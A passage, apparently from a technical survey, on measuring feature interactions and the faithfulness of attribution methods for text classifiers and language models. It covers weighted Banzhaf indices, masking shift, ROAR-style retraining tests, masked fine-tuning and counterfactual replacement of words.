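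Let $S$ be the group of features whose interaction we want, and let the context $T$ be the set of other features that stay in the text. The interaction of the group in that context is its discrete derivative,

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

For a pair, this is the earlier four-term formula, with the words in $T$ present in every term. The Shapley, Banzhaf and weighted Banzhaf interaction indices are all averages of such derivatives,

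$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} w(T)\,\Delta_S v(T),$$

where the weights are never negative and sum to 1. The indices differ only in the weights. The formulas below, for a group of $s$ features in a text of $n$ and a context of $t$ features, come from Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, and from Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*.

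| Index | Weight of one context, $w(T)$ | Context sizes with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $\dfrac{1}{(n-s+1)\binom{n-s}{t}}$ | all sizes equally |
| Banzhaf | $\dfrac{1}{2^{\,n-s}}$ | about half of the other features |
| Weighted Banzhaf | $p^{t}(1-p)^{n-s-t}$ | about a share $p$ of the other features |

The Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight, so medium-sized contexts together get more weight than very small or very large ones because there are far more of them. For a pair of words in a twenty-word text, the total weight is divided among context sizes as follows.

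| Other words present (of 18) | Shapley | Banzhaf | Weighted, $p=0.1$ | Weighted, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 31.6% | 4.8% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| 6 to 12 | 36.8% | 90.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 13 to 18 | 31.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |

Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley index is the average of the weighted Banzhaf index over all keep rates from 0 to 1. One could therefore estimate it by picking a keep rate at random, drawing a context at that rate, computing the derivative, and averaging the results over many repetitions. Some of those contexts would be nearly empty and others nearly complete.

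Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, criticise this equal treatment of context sizes for single features. Some sizes may be more informative than others, but the Shapley value must weight them equally for its scores to sum to the total change in the output. In linear models with two correlated features, they found inputs for which the Shapley value ranked the less influential feature first, more often at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2. However, their examples use conditional fillers. With a fixed baseline, a feature in a linear model has the same effect in every context, so the weights don't change its score.

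In trained networks, the context size seems to matter. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, computed the average interaction of a pair of features separately for each context size. Interactions were strong when very few or nearly all of the other features were present, and weak in between. An earlier version covered only image networks and simple feed-forward networks, but the 2025 version also includes language transformers, with four architectures and three datasets. If this holds generally, the Banzhaf index puts most of its weight on the context sizes where the average interaction is weakest.

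Some of this dip would occur without any learning. A pair in a twenty-word text has one empty context and one full context, but 48,620 contexts of nine words, and derivatives with different signs cancel in the average. If $v(S)$ were an independent random number for every mask, the average over nine-word contexts would typically be about 220 times smaller than the value for the empty or full context. A small Banzhaf score therefore doesn't mean that a pair rarely interacts.

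### An interaction that changes sign

Suppose a sentiment model reads "The soup is not only good but cheap", and masks can remove "not", "only" and "good" while the other words stay. These scores are invented:

| Which of "not" and "good" stays | Score without "only" | Score with "only" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| "not" | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| "good" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| both | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Interaction of "not" and "good"** | **−0.4** | **0.6** |

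Without "only", the word "not" turns praise into a complaint. With "only", it is part of a phrase that strengthens the praise. Since "only" is present with probability $p$, the weighted Banzhaf interaction is

$$I_p = -0.4(1-p)+0.6p = p-0.4.$$

The interaction score is −0.3 at a keep rate of 0.1, 0.1 at 0.5 and 0.5 at 0.9, and it changes sign at a keep rate of 0.4. The Shapley and Banzhaf interactions are both 0.1, because the two indices have the same weights when there is only one other word. Two analysts can agree about every output of the model and still report −0.3 and 0.5, because they disagree about how often "only" should be present.

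The score rises by 1.0 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, and this is exactly the interaction among all three words, $0.6-(-0.4)$. Marichal and Mathonet give the general rule,

$$I_p(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S} a(T)\,p^{|T|-|S|},$$

where $a(T)$ is the interaction of the group $T$ when every feature outside it is missing. The score for a pair therefore depends on the keep rate only through larger groups that contain the pair. If no such group interacts, the pair has the same score at every keep rate. Computing the score at two or three keep rates is thus a cheap check for larger interactions that a list of pairs would leave out.

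Averaging over contexts can also cancel an interaction completely. In an example from Marichal and Mathonet, the output is 1 when at least two of three features are present, as in a spam filter that requires two of three warning words. Any two of the words have an interaction of 1 when the third is missing, because both are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either one is enough. The weighted index at keep rate $p$ is $1-2p$. At a keep rate of 0.5, both this index and the Shapley interaction are zero, even though the pair interacts strongly in every context.

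Some recent work on language models uses the limit $p=0$, in which only the empty context counts. This index is the Möbius transform, $a(T)$ in the formula above. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an AND interaction and applies it to one component of the model's output. Its example is "He is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the same sentence, with the log-odds of the correct next token as the output. To compute this interaction, one runs the model with only the two words unmasked, with only each one unmasked in turn, and with every word masked.

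The AND interactions of all the groups within a masked text sum exactly to the output on that text. This holds for any value function, because $2^n$ coefficients can reproduce any $2^n$ outputs, so the exact match isn't evidence that the model combines words through these interactions. The match also requires all the groups. In the soup sentence, the AND interaction of "not" and "good" is −0.4, and the three-word group has the remaining 1.0. Someone who looked only at the pairs would get the wrong sign for the intact sentence.

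### An additive surrogate for two words that work together

An analyst who fits a surrogate also chooses an index, even if unintentionally. Suppose the fit weights masks by their probability at keep rate $p$, and the surrogate has terms for groups of up to $k$ features. Marichal and Mathonet prove that the coefficients for groups of exactly $k$ features are then the weighted Banzhaf interactions at that keep rate. The slopes of a linear surrogate, where $k=1$, are therefore the weighted Banzhaf values.

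Consider a model that outputs 1 if two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for words that stay and 0 for words that are missing, the model is $x_1x_2$. Adding the first word raises the output by 1 if the second is present, which happens with probability $p$, so each slope is $p$. The surrogate's average must equal the model's average of $p^2$, so the intercept is $p^2-2p^2=-p^2$. The best linear surrogate at keep rate $p$ is

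$$g_p = p\,x_1+p\,x_2-p^2,$$

and its error has a simple form, $x_1x_2-g_p=(x_1-p)(x_2-p)$. At $p=0.5$ the surrogate is $0.5x_1+0.5x_2-0.25$:

| Words present | Model | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| one | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The surrogate is off by 0.25 on every mask, so its mean squared error is 0.0625 on any set of test masks. Its $R^2$ does depend on the test masks, because it divides this error by the variance of the model's output. The output is 1 with probability $p^2$, so its variance is $p^2(1-p^2)$ and $R^2 = 1 - 0.0625/[p^2(1-p^2)]$. If the analyst instead refits the surrogate at the test keep rate $p$, the mean squared error is $p^2(1-p)^2$ and $R^2$ simplifies to $2p/(1+p)$.

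| Keep rate of the test masks | Variance of the output | $R^2$ of the surrogate fitted at 0.5 | $R^2$ after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | −5.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1539 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The surrogate is no less accurate at a keep rate of 0.1, where it scores −5.3, than at 0.5. At 0.1, both words are present in only 1% of masks, so the output is almost always 0. A constant guess of 0.01 then has a squared error of 0.0099, while a surrogate that always misses by 0.25 has a squared error of 0.0625. A negative $R^2$ means that a constant equal to the average output would have been more accurate. A low score can therefore come from the test masks instead of from any fault in the method. The $R^2$ figures for interaction methods such as SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX are likewise hard to interpret without the keep rate of their test masks.

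But refitting at 0.1 raises the score only to 0.18. This remaining failure comes from the surrogate, because no linear function can represent that each word matters only when the other is present. A surrogate with a product term equals $x_1x_2$, so it has no error at any keep rate and never needs refitting.

The 0.95 may be more misleading than the −5.3. A researcher who saw it might conclude that the two words contribute separately, although neither has any effect without the other. The surrogate fitted at 0.9 predicts 0.99 when both words are present and 0.09 when one is missing, both close to the true values. It predicts −0.81 instead of 0 when both are missing, but only 1% of masks drawn at 0.9 remove both words. The same surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.10 on masks drawn at 0.5 and −53 on masks drawn at 0.1.

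Larger groups show the same pattern more strongly. If the model needs five words to be present instead of two, the best linear surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.16 at a keep rate of 0.5 and 0.80 at 0.9. When masks keep nearly all the words, most masks that break the group remove just one of its words, and an additive surrogate can predict the effect of one removal well. Such a surrogate may be enough to find which single deletion would change the output, but it doesn't show what happens after several deletions or whether the words work together.

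### What a high keep rate costs

At a keep rate of 0.9, a twenty-word text loses only two words on average, so it stays close to the model's training data. For this reason, *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) makes the keep rate a setting in FIxLIP, its method for explaining models that match images with captions. However, masks drawn at a high keep rate provide less information about interactions.

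To measure the interaction of two words, one has to see the output when both are missing. With independent masks this happens 25% of the time at a keep rate of 0.5 and 1% of the time at 0.9. For three words, the figures are 12.5% and 0.1%. Marichal and Mathonet's analysis of $R^2$ gives the effect exactly. The interaction of a group of $s$ features accounts for a share

$$\frac{I_p(S)^2\,[p(1-p)]^{s}}{\sigma^2}$$

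of the variation in the output, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output over all masks. In the two-word model the interaction is 1 at every keep rate, but its share of the variation is 82% at 0.1, 33% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.9. These are the parts that the refitted linear surrogates missed.

The factor $[p(1-p)]^s$ also determines roughly how many masks an analyst needs. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces this factor about 8-fold for a pair of words, 21-fold for three and 165-fold for five. If the rest of the variation in the output stays the same, estimating an interaction of a given size with the same precision requires that many times as many model runs. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) shows that, for linear surrogates, the distribution of masks determines how much each run reveals about the scores, and that no fitting procedure can reliably recover the scores from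 too few runs.

For a group chosen in advance, an analyst can avoid this problem by keeping each word of the group with probability 1/2 and each surrounding word with probability 0.9. This gives enough masks in which the whole group is missing, while the context stays nearly complete. Thies and colleagues prove that, for masks of this kind, the variance of a simple estimator based on $m$ masks is at most $4^s\max|v|^2/m$, whatever the weights on the contexts. If every surrounding word is kept, scoring a pair takes only four runs of the model.

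Analysts usually don't know which groups of words to examine. A hundred-word text has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Measuring all of them in the full context would take 166,751 runs, including those for the intact text and for single words. Masks drawn at a keep rate of 0.5 need fewer runs because each run contributes to the estimate for every group. Analysts could search for candidate groups at 0.5 and then measure the strongest ones near the full text, but this search would miss pairs like those in the spam filter, whose average interaction at 0.5 is zero.

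### Masking shift with a perfect surrogate

Masking shift causes none of the errors in the two-word example, because the model is a formula that gives the intended output on all four masks. The drop in the surrogate's score when the keep rate changes is mask-size shift, and adding a product term to the surrogate removes it.

Masking shift would remain even then. Suppose a network has learned the same rule from texts that always contained at least one of the two words. Its output when both are missing then depends largely on the random seed, as with the single-word classifier and its mask token. If one seed gives an output of 0, the interaction is 1. If another gives 0.6, the interaction is $1-0-0+0.6=1.6$, and the surrogate is $0.6-0.6x_1-0.6x_2+1.6x_1x_2$. The surrogates for both seeds have an $R^2$ of 1 at every keep rate, yet their interaction scores differ by 0.6.

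The keep rate affects both problems, which makes a change in a score hard to interpret. In the soup sentence, the interaction between "not" and "good" goes from 0.5 to −0.3 as the keep rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1. This may be because the model has learned what "not only" means, or because "The soup is not ___ good but cheap" is unlike anything in its training data and its score of −0.3 for that text is an accident. Trying more keep rates can't distinguish these explanations, because every version of the score uses the same outputs. Distinguishing them requires changing the outputs, either by filling the gap differently or by training the model on text with gaps.

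## Tests that train the model on masked text

If a model has trained on sentences with gaps, such as "The soup is not ___ good but cheap", its output for such a sentence reflects something it learned from data. Some researchers therefore train a new model each time they remove features. Others train one model on randomly masked text and use it for every explanation and test.

### Remove and retrain

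ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is the test that Hooker and colleagues designed around their ImageNet experiment. It grades an attribution method over a whole dataset instead of grading a single explanation:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Use the attribution method to score every feature of every training and test example.
3. In each example, replace the top-scored share of the features, say 30%, with an uninformative value.
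4. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen features and compare the two accuracies.

The method passes if removing the text it selects lowers accuracy more than removing random text does. The new model has trained on text with gaps, so the difference can't be explained by the gaps being unfamiliar.

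Three popular methods, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), did no better than random removal on photographs of everyday objects, food and birds, whatever share of the pixels Hooker and colleagues removed. All three had seemed to work when tested on the original network. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random removal. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes their variance. The comparison required 2,700 training runs, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets.

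A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. Accuracy may stay high because the removed features were useless, or because other features contain the same information.

### Words that repeat the same evidence

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either "great" or "liked" is enough to show that the review is positive. Suppose that a model relies only on "great" and a method correctly ranks this word first. ROAR masks "great" and trains a new model, which can learn from "liked" instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the method fails the test even though its ranking was correct.

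Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores after each round of masking. It masks the top 10% of the tokens, trains a new model, uses that model to score the remaining tokens, masks another 10%, and repeats until every token is masked. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, so "liked" is soon masked too. On the sixteen-number dataset from the ImageNet paper, with a linear model's weights as the scores, Recursive ROAR, unlike plain ROAR, gave the same curve as the correct ranking. When models used hospital records of about 2,200 words to detect diabetes, the gradient beat random masking only with the recursive version.

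Masking in steps of 10% still misses some redundancy between tokens. One of the networks that Madsen and colleagues tested read at most 512 tokens of each diabetes record. When they used integrated gradients to choose 10% of these tokens, about 51, and masked them all at once, performance fell to 65%. When they masked one token at a time and recomputed the scores after each, performance fell to 55% after ten tokens.

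They summarise each result in a single number. Let $b(r)$ be the performance of a model trained and tested with a random share $r$ of the tokens masked, and $p(r)$ its performance when the method chooses which tokens to mask. The relative area between the curves is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl[b(r)-p(r)\bigr]\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl[b(r)-b(1)\bigr]\,dr}.$$

The denominator is the area for an ideal method, whose first removal destroys all the useful information. Random masking therefore scores 0%, the ideal method scores 100%, and a method that does worse than random masking scores below 0%.

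The experiments covered eight datasets and two networks, with five seeds each. The networks were an LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word, with an attention layer on top, and RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. The table gives RACU in per cent for four of the datasets. SST and IMDB contain film reviews. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in bAbI-3 is to answer questions about short artificial stories.

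| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best in every test. Integrated gradients was the best of these methods for RoBERTa on SNLI but worse than random for the LSTM on the same data. It also needed 50 times as many gradient calculations as the plain gradient, often without a better result. If rankings change this much between two small networks, they are a poor guide to which method suits a current language model.

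For SNLI, Madsen and colleagues masked only the first of the two sentences, and a model can often infer the answer from the second. Masking the whole first sentence lowered RoBERTa's performance only from 91% to 71%, so its 56.7% is a share of that fairly small drop.

Retraining can also leak the correct label, because the scores explain that label and the masks therefore depend on it. If a method gives "bad" a high score in negative reviews and a low score in positive ones such as "not bad at all", masking leaves "bad" only in positive reviews, and the new model can learn that the word signals praise. Performance may then rise as more words are masked. This happened with RoBERTa on bAbI-3, so the −27.9% may partly reflect leaked labels. Madsen and colleagues argue that such a leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

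### Scattered and clustered masks

A method can also get a better ROAR score for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal without access to its source can't add information about the source. Blurring an attribution map without using the model or the image therefore can't add information about the model, so a better ROAR score after blurring must have some other cause.

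Two rankings that ignore the model suggest the cause. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from bird photographs and retrained, accuracy was 71.0%. When they instead removed a random rectangle covering half of the image, accuracy was 28.2%. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle may cover the bird's whole head.

They then applied two simple filters, Gaussian smoothing and max-pooling, to nine kinds of attribution map and baseline on three image datasets, with 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels removed. Smoothing improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and max-pooling in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to leak less information through the shape of the mask, had the same weakness: smoothing improved its score in 78 comparisons and max-pooling in 76. Smoother maps scored better even without filtering, and a linear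 fit between smoothness and retrained accuracy had an $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.95.

This weakens the original ROAR ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Some of these two methods' lead over random pixel removal may come from this clustering.

Song and colleagues also prove that the ROAR score can improve when an attribution map loses all its information about the model. In their example, an input has two independent random bits, and the label equals the first. The attribution method ranks either bit first with equal probability, depending on a property of the model, and ROAR removes the top-ranked bit. The best possible retrained classifier has an accuracy of 75%. If a filter replaces every map with a constant one that ranks the first bit first, the label becomes unpredictable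 and accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

However, any model that predicts this label well must use the first bit. The constant map would therefore correctly explain such a model, even though the map contains no information about the model in the technical sense. The proof shows that ROAR doesn't measure this information, but not that the maps ROAR ranks higher are wrong. The clustering experiments are stronger evidence against the test.

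All of these experiments used images, and Song and colleagues say that biases may differ in text. A similar effect seems plausible, since masking all of "I really liked it" leaves fewer clues than masking four words in different sentences. Recursive ROAR compares each method with randomly masked tokens, which are mostly scattered. A method that tends to pick whole phrases might therefore do well partly because the tokens it masks are adjacent. Masking random phrases of the same length would control for this.

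### A separate model as the judge

ROAR's results describe newly trained models rather than the one that produced the explanations. Madsen and colleagues accept this and present their scores as properties of an architecture on a task. EVAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, also relies on a separate model but doesn't need a new one for each removal. It trains an evaluator on masked inputs and uses it to grade explanations of the original model. Masked text is then in-distribution for the evaluator, but Hase and colleagues object that the grades may not reflect faithfulness to the original model.

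This could go wrong with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". A correct explanation ranks "Posting" high. But an evaluator trained on many posts with this word masked may have learned to use "church" and "God" as well. Removing "Posting" would then barely change the evaluator's confidence, and the correct explanation would score poorly. An explanation that ranked "church" high might score well, even if the classifier did not use that word.

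### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues avoid a separate judge by training the model under study on masked text. Before doing so, they measured how ordinary models respond to five ways of removing a word:

- **Attention mask:** the word stays in the text, but the network can't attend to it.
- **Mask token:** the model's mask token replaces the word.
- **Slice out:** the word disappears and the text becomes shorter.
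- **Zero vector:** zeros replace the word's embedding.
- **Marginalize:** a language model such as BERT suggests fillers, and the classifier's outputs for them are averaged according to how likely each filler is.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, the same ones for all five methods, and measured accuracy. They reasoned that if the missing tokens are the same, any difference in accuracy must come from how unfamiliar the altered text is.

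The attention mask and the mask token reduced performance the least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

That last result is surprising, because fillers from a language model should produce the most natural text. It also shows a weakness in using accuracy to measure unfamiliarity. If 80% of a review is missing, the language model generates most of a new review, which may express the opposite opinion. The classifier can then classify the new text correctly but be marked wrong against the original review's label. Accuracy is a more reasonable measure for the other four methods, which add no new words.

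In Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every example to the training batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. They measured its effect on the accuracy of BERT on SNLI, using every removal method except marginalizing, which would have been too slow. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, so the remaining features had contained useful information that the ordinary model couldn't use, as with the ImageNet networks. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. The largest reported was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed. On ordinary text, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

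Training on masked text also changed faithfulness scores. The researchers trained ten ordinary and ten masked-trained BERT models on each dataset, and compared explanation methods that were each allowed about 1,000 runs of the model. One method was random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best comprehensiveness. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, where higher is better.

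| Dataset | Random search, ordinary model | Random search, masked-trained model | LIME, ordinary model | LIME, masked-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | 47.60 | 33.97 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | 33.86 | 22.06 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | 39.75 | 28.57 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, random search lost 24.16 points, well beyond the margins of error of about 3 to 4 points. Hase and colleagues explain that when input is unfamiliar, it is easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. Random search tries a thousand sets, so it will find some of these. Part of the original 55.78 points therefore probably came from unfamiliar input. Random search was also ahead of LIME on the ordinary model but behind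 it on the one trained on masked text.

The sufficiency results on SNLI support the same conclusion. For the ordinary model, random search found small sets of words with an average sufficiency of −1.54, where lower is better. A negative value means the model was more confident with most of the text missing than with all of it. After Counterfactual Training, the average was 15.38. But sufficiency changed little on the other datasets in the table.

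Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because the training changed what the model relies on. Suppose that "superb" and "excellent" always appear together in a set of positive reviews. An ordinary model can reach full accuracy by using "superb" alone, and removing that word sharply lowers its confidence. Masked training often hides "superb" and leaves "excellent", which teaches the model to accept either, so removing "superb" then changes almost nothing. The second model has lower comprehensiveness, but both scores correctly describe their models. The BoolQ result may reflect both this effect and the removal of accidents, and the two figures alone aren't enough to separate them.

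The masks used in training also differ from some of those in the test. The training copies keep 5 to 50% of the tokens, which suits sufficiency, but comprehensiveness keeps 50 to 95%. The model was trained on heavily masked text and complete text, with little in between, so its behaviour on lightly masked text is partly an extrapolation from the two.

Counterfactual Training was meant to make explanations depend on what the model learned instead of on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. Higher accuracy on masked text doesn't prove that it worked, and Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee the training removes the seed's influence.

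### Models that allow faithfulness to be measured

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) extends this approach to text with any share of its words masked, and adds a statistical check that the masked text is in-distribution for the model. The paper uses masked language models, which are pretrained to predict hidden words. But pretraining usually hides only 12 or 15% of the words, and the models may lose the ability to handle masks during fine-tuning.

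Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact. For each example in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and hides that share of the tokens at random. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa performed as well on unmasked text after this training as after normal fine-tuning, although it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. Some of the larger models failed to train reliably on two of the artificial story tasks.

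A simple test masks every token in the text. The only information left is the text's length, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models fine-tuned in the normal way did worse than that, while models with masked fine-tuning matched it.

For partly masked text there is no such benchmark, so Madsen and colleagues look inside the network, using a method called MaSF:

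1. Mask the validation data at random, as in training, and record the distribution of the network's internal values.
2. Mask each test example according to the attribution method under study.
3. Find where each internal value for this example falls in the recorded distribution, and convert this to a p-value, which is small if the value is unusually extreme.
4. Combine the p-values for all the internal values and all the examples, and treat a result below 5% as evidence of out-of-distribution input.

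Using the attribution method to mask text in step 2 matters because its masks are not random. In nearly all cases, the test showed no evidence of unfamiliar input after masked fine-tuning. The main exceptions were fully masked texts in a few datasets. Madsen and colleagues attribute these exceptions to a shortage of such texts in the recorded distribution. After normal fine-tuning, masked text often failed the test.

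They acknowledge that passing the test doesn't prove the input is familiar to the network. Training on random masks could in principle cover every possible mask, but in practice it doesn't. For a text of twenty tokens, a particular set of five missing tokens comes up about once in 326,000 masked copies. An attribution method may repeatedly choose the sets that change the output the most. The network has to generalise to those sets from other masks, and the statistical test can only detect failures that show up in the network's internal values.

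The faithfulness test then follows Recursive ROAR, except that the same model stays in use throughout, with no retraining. These are the RACU scores, in per cent, for RoBERTa on SST-2 and on bAbI-2, another set of artificial stories:

| Attribution method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9 | 96.3 |
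| Input times gradient, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search, signed | 187.3 | 139.2 |

A signed method separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, while an unsigned method ranks words only by the size of their effect. Masking the supporting words first leaves the opposing ones in place, which can make the model predict the wrong class. Its performance can then fall below its performance with no words, which is why some scores exceed 100%.

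Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods which mask words, such as leave-one-out and beam search, are consistently the most faithful. The table supports this for SST-2, but on bAbI-2 leave-one-out is level with integrated gradients among the signed methods and slightly behind it among the unsigned ones. Much of the apparent advantage of masking in these two datasets comes from using signed scores. Beam search also has a built-in advantage because it searches for the masking order that lowers the model's performance fastest, and the test gives such orders the highest scores.

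The gradient scores are higher than under Recursive ROAR, where RoBERTa's plain gradient got 26.1% on the film-review sentences and 57.8% on bAbI-2. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes partly from avoiding leaked labels and partly from masked training making the network more robust. They didn't run the same test on normally fine-tuned models because they consider its results invalid when masked text is unfamiliar to the model. So the experiment can't show how much masked fine-tuning improves the explanations.

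### From small classifiers to large language models

Masked training works best when the model it produces is the one people use. The scores then describe the deployed model, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary text is small or absent. But developers have to choose this approach before deployment. Training an existing model further on masked text creates a different model, and a correct explanation of the new model can be wrong for the old one, as in the example of "superb" and "excellent". An auditor who can only send text to a company's model can't use this approach.

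Compute requirements matter most for ROAR. Testing one attribution method on one dataset with Recursive ROAR takes 45 trained models, one for each of five seeds at every 10% step from 10% to 90%. This was practical for the 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa that Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned, but Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-70B has 560 times as many parameters. The attribution method also has to score every training example at each step, which rules out slow methods such as SHAP even for small models. Masked fine-tuning needs only one training run per model, so it would scale much better.

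Most large generative models are causal language models, which predict each word from the words before it and were not originally trained with a mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one by hiding random input words during further training while the model continues to generate text as usual. They expect this to be harder than with RoBERTa and leave it to future work, but note that Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea to causal models in 2021.

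Researchers can also test large models without retraining them, by perturbing the input to a fixed model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new attribution method on models up to Llama-3.1-70B. The method combines the flow of attention through the network, the curvature of the output (how its gradient changes), and the change in next-word probabilities when a token is masked. The main results use two faithfulness measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which perturb the input according to the attribution scores and record how the output shifts. On a test of long-range dependencies with the 70-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 9.9 on Soft-NC, and the next-best method scored 1.55.

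Neither measure retrains the model, so masking shift can affect both the test and the part of HETA that masks tokens. If masking a token changes the model's output a lot just because gaps are unfamiliar, the token may get a high score, and perturbing it in the test may appear to confirm that score. The size of HETA's lead doesn't show how much of it comes from this effect.

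## Tests that change how words are removed

Retraining adapts the model to masked text. Other researchers leave the model as it is and change how they remove words. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods and found that replacing a word with the mask token does fairly little damage with BERT. This is because BERT learned to use that token in its original training. Most large language models learned only to predict the next token and have no mask token with a learned meaning.

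Deleting a word avoids the unfamiliar symbol, but the later words move up and the first of them follows a different word. A next-token model computes its representation of each word from the words before it, so the deletion affects its representations of all the later words. Sometimes the result is fluent but means something else. Deleting "only" from "The soup is not only good but cheap" leaves "The soup is not good but cheap", which a reviewer might well write. The model's score then falls because the new sentence contains a complaint that the original didn't.

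Removing a word can produce text unlike the training data, or ordinary text that contains new information. Methods that reduce one of these problems often make the other worse.

### Replacement with plausible text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace important words with other words. Their test uses counterfactuals, which are altered texts that the model classifies differently from the original. A second language model, the editor, writes them:

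1. Score each token by how much it favours the predicted label over the runner-up.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens with placeholders, and give the editor this text and the runner-up label.
3. Run the original model on the text that the editor returns.
4. If the label hasn't changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to a limit of 50%.

An attribution method does well if the editor has to replace only a few tokens to change the label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three open models, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B, as editors by hiding 5 to 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and teaching the models to restore them. They studied two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They fine-tuned one version for each classification task and used a prompt to give the task to the other, the standard instruction-tuned version.

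They also checked whether the altered texts were in-distribution. They ran the model on 200 original texts and recorded each text's negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives the text's actual tokens low probabilities. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if its value was above the 99th percentile for the original texts. The table gives the percentage of altered texts that were out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, averaged over masking levels from 10 to 50%. Each column is for a different attribution method used to choose the words. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear surrogate.

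| How the words were removed | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-J-6B editor | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Attention blocked | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

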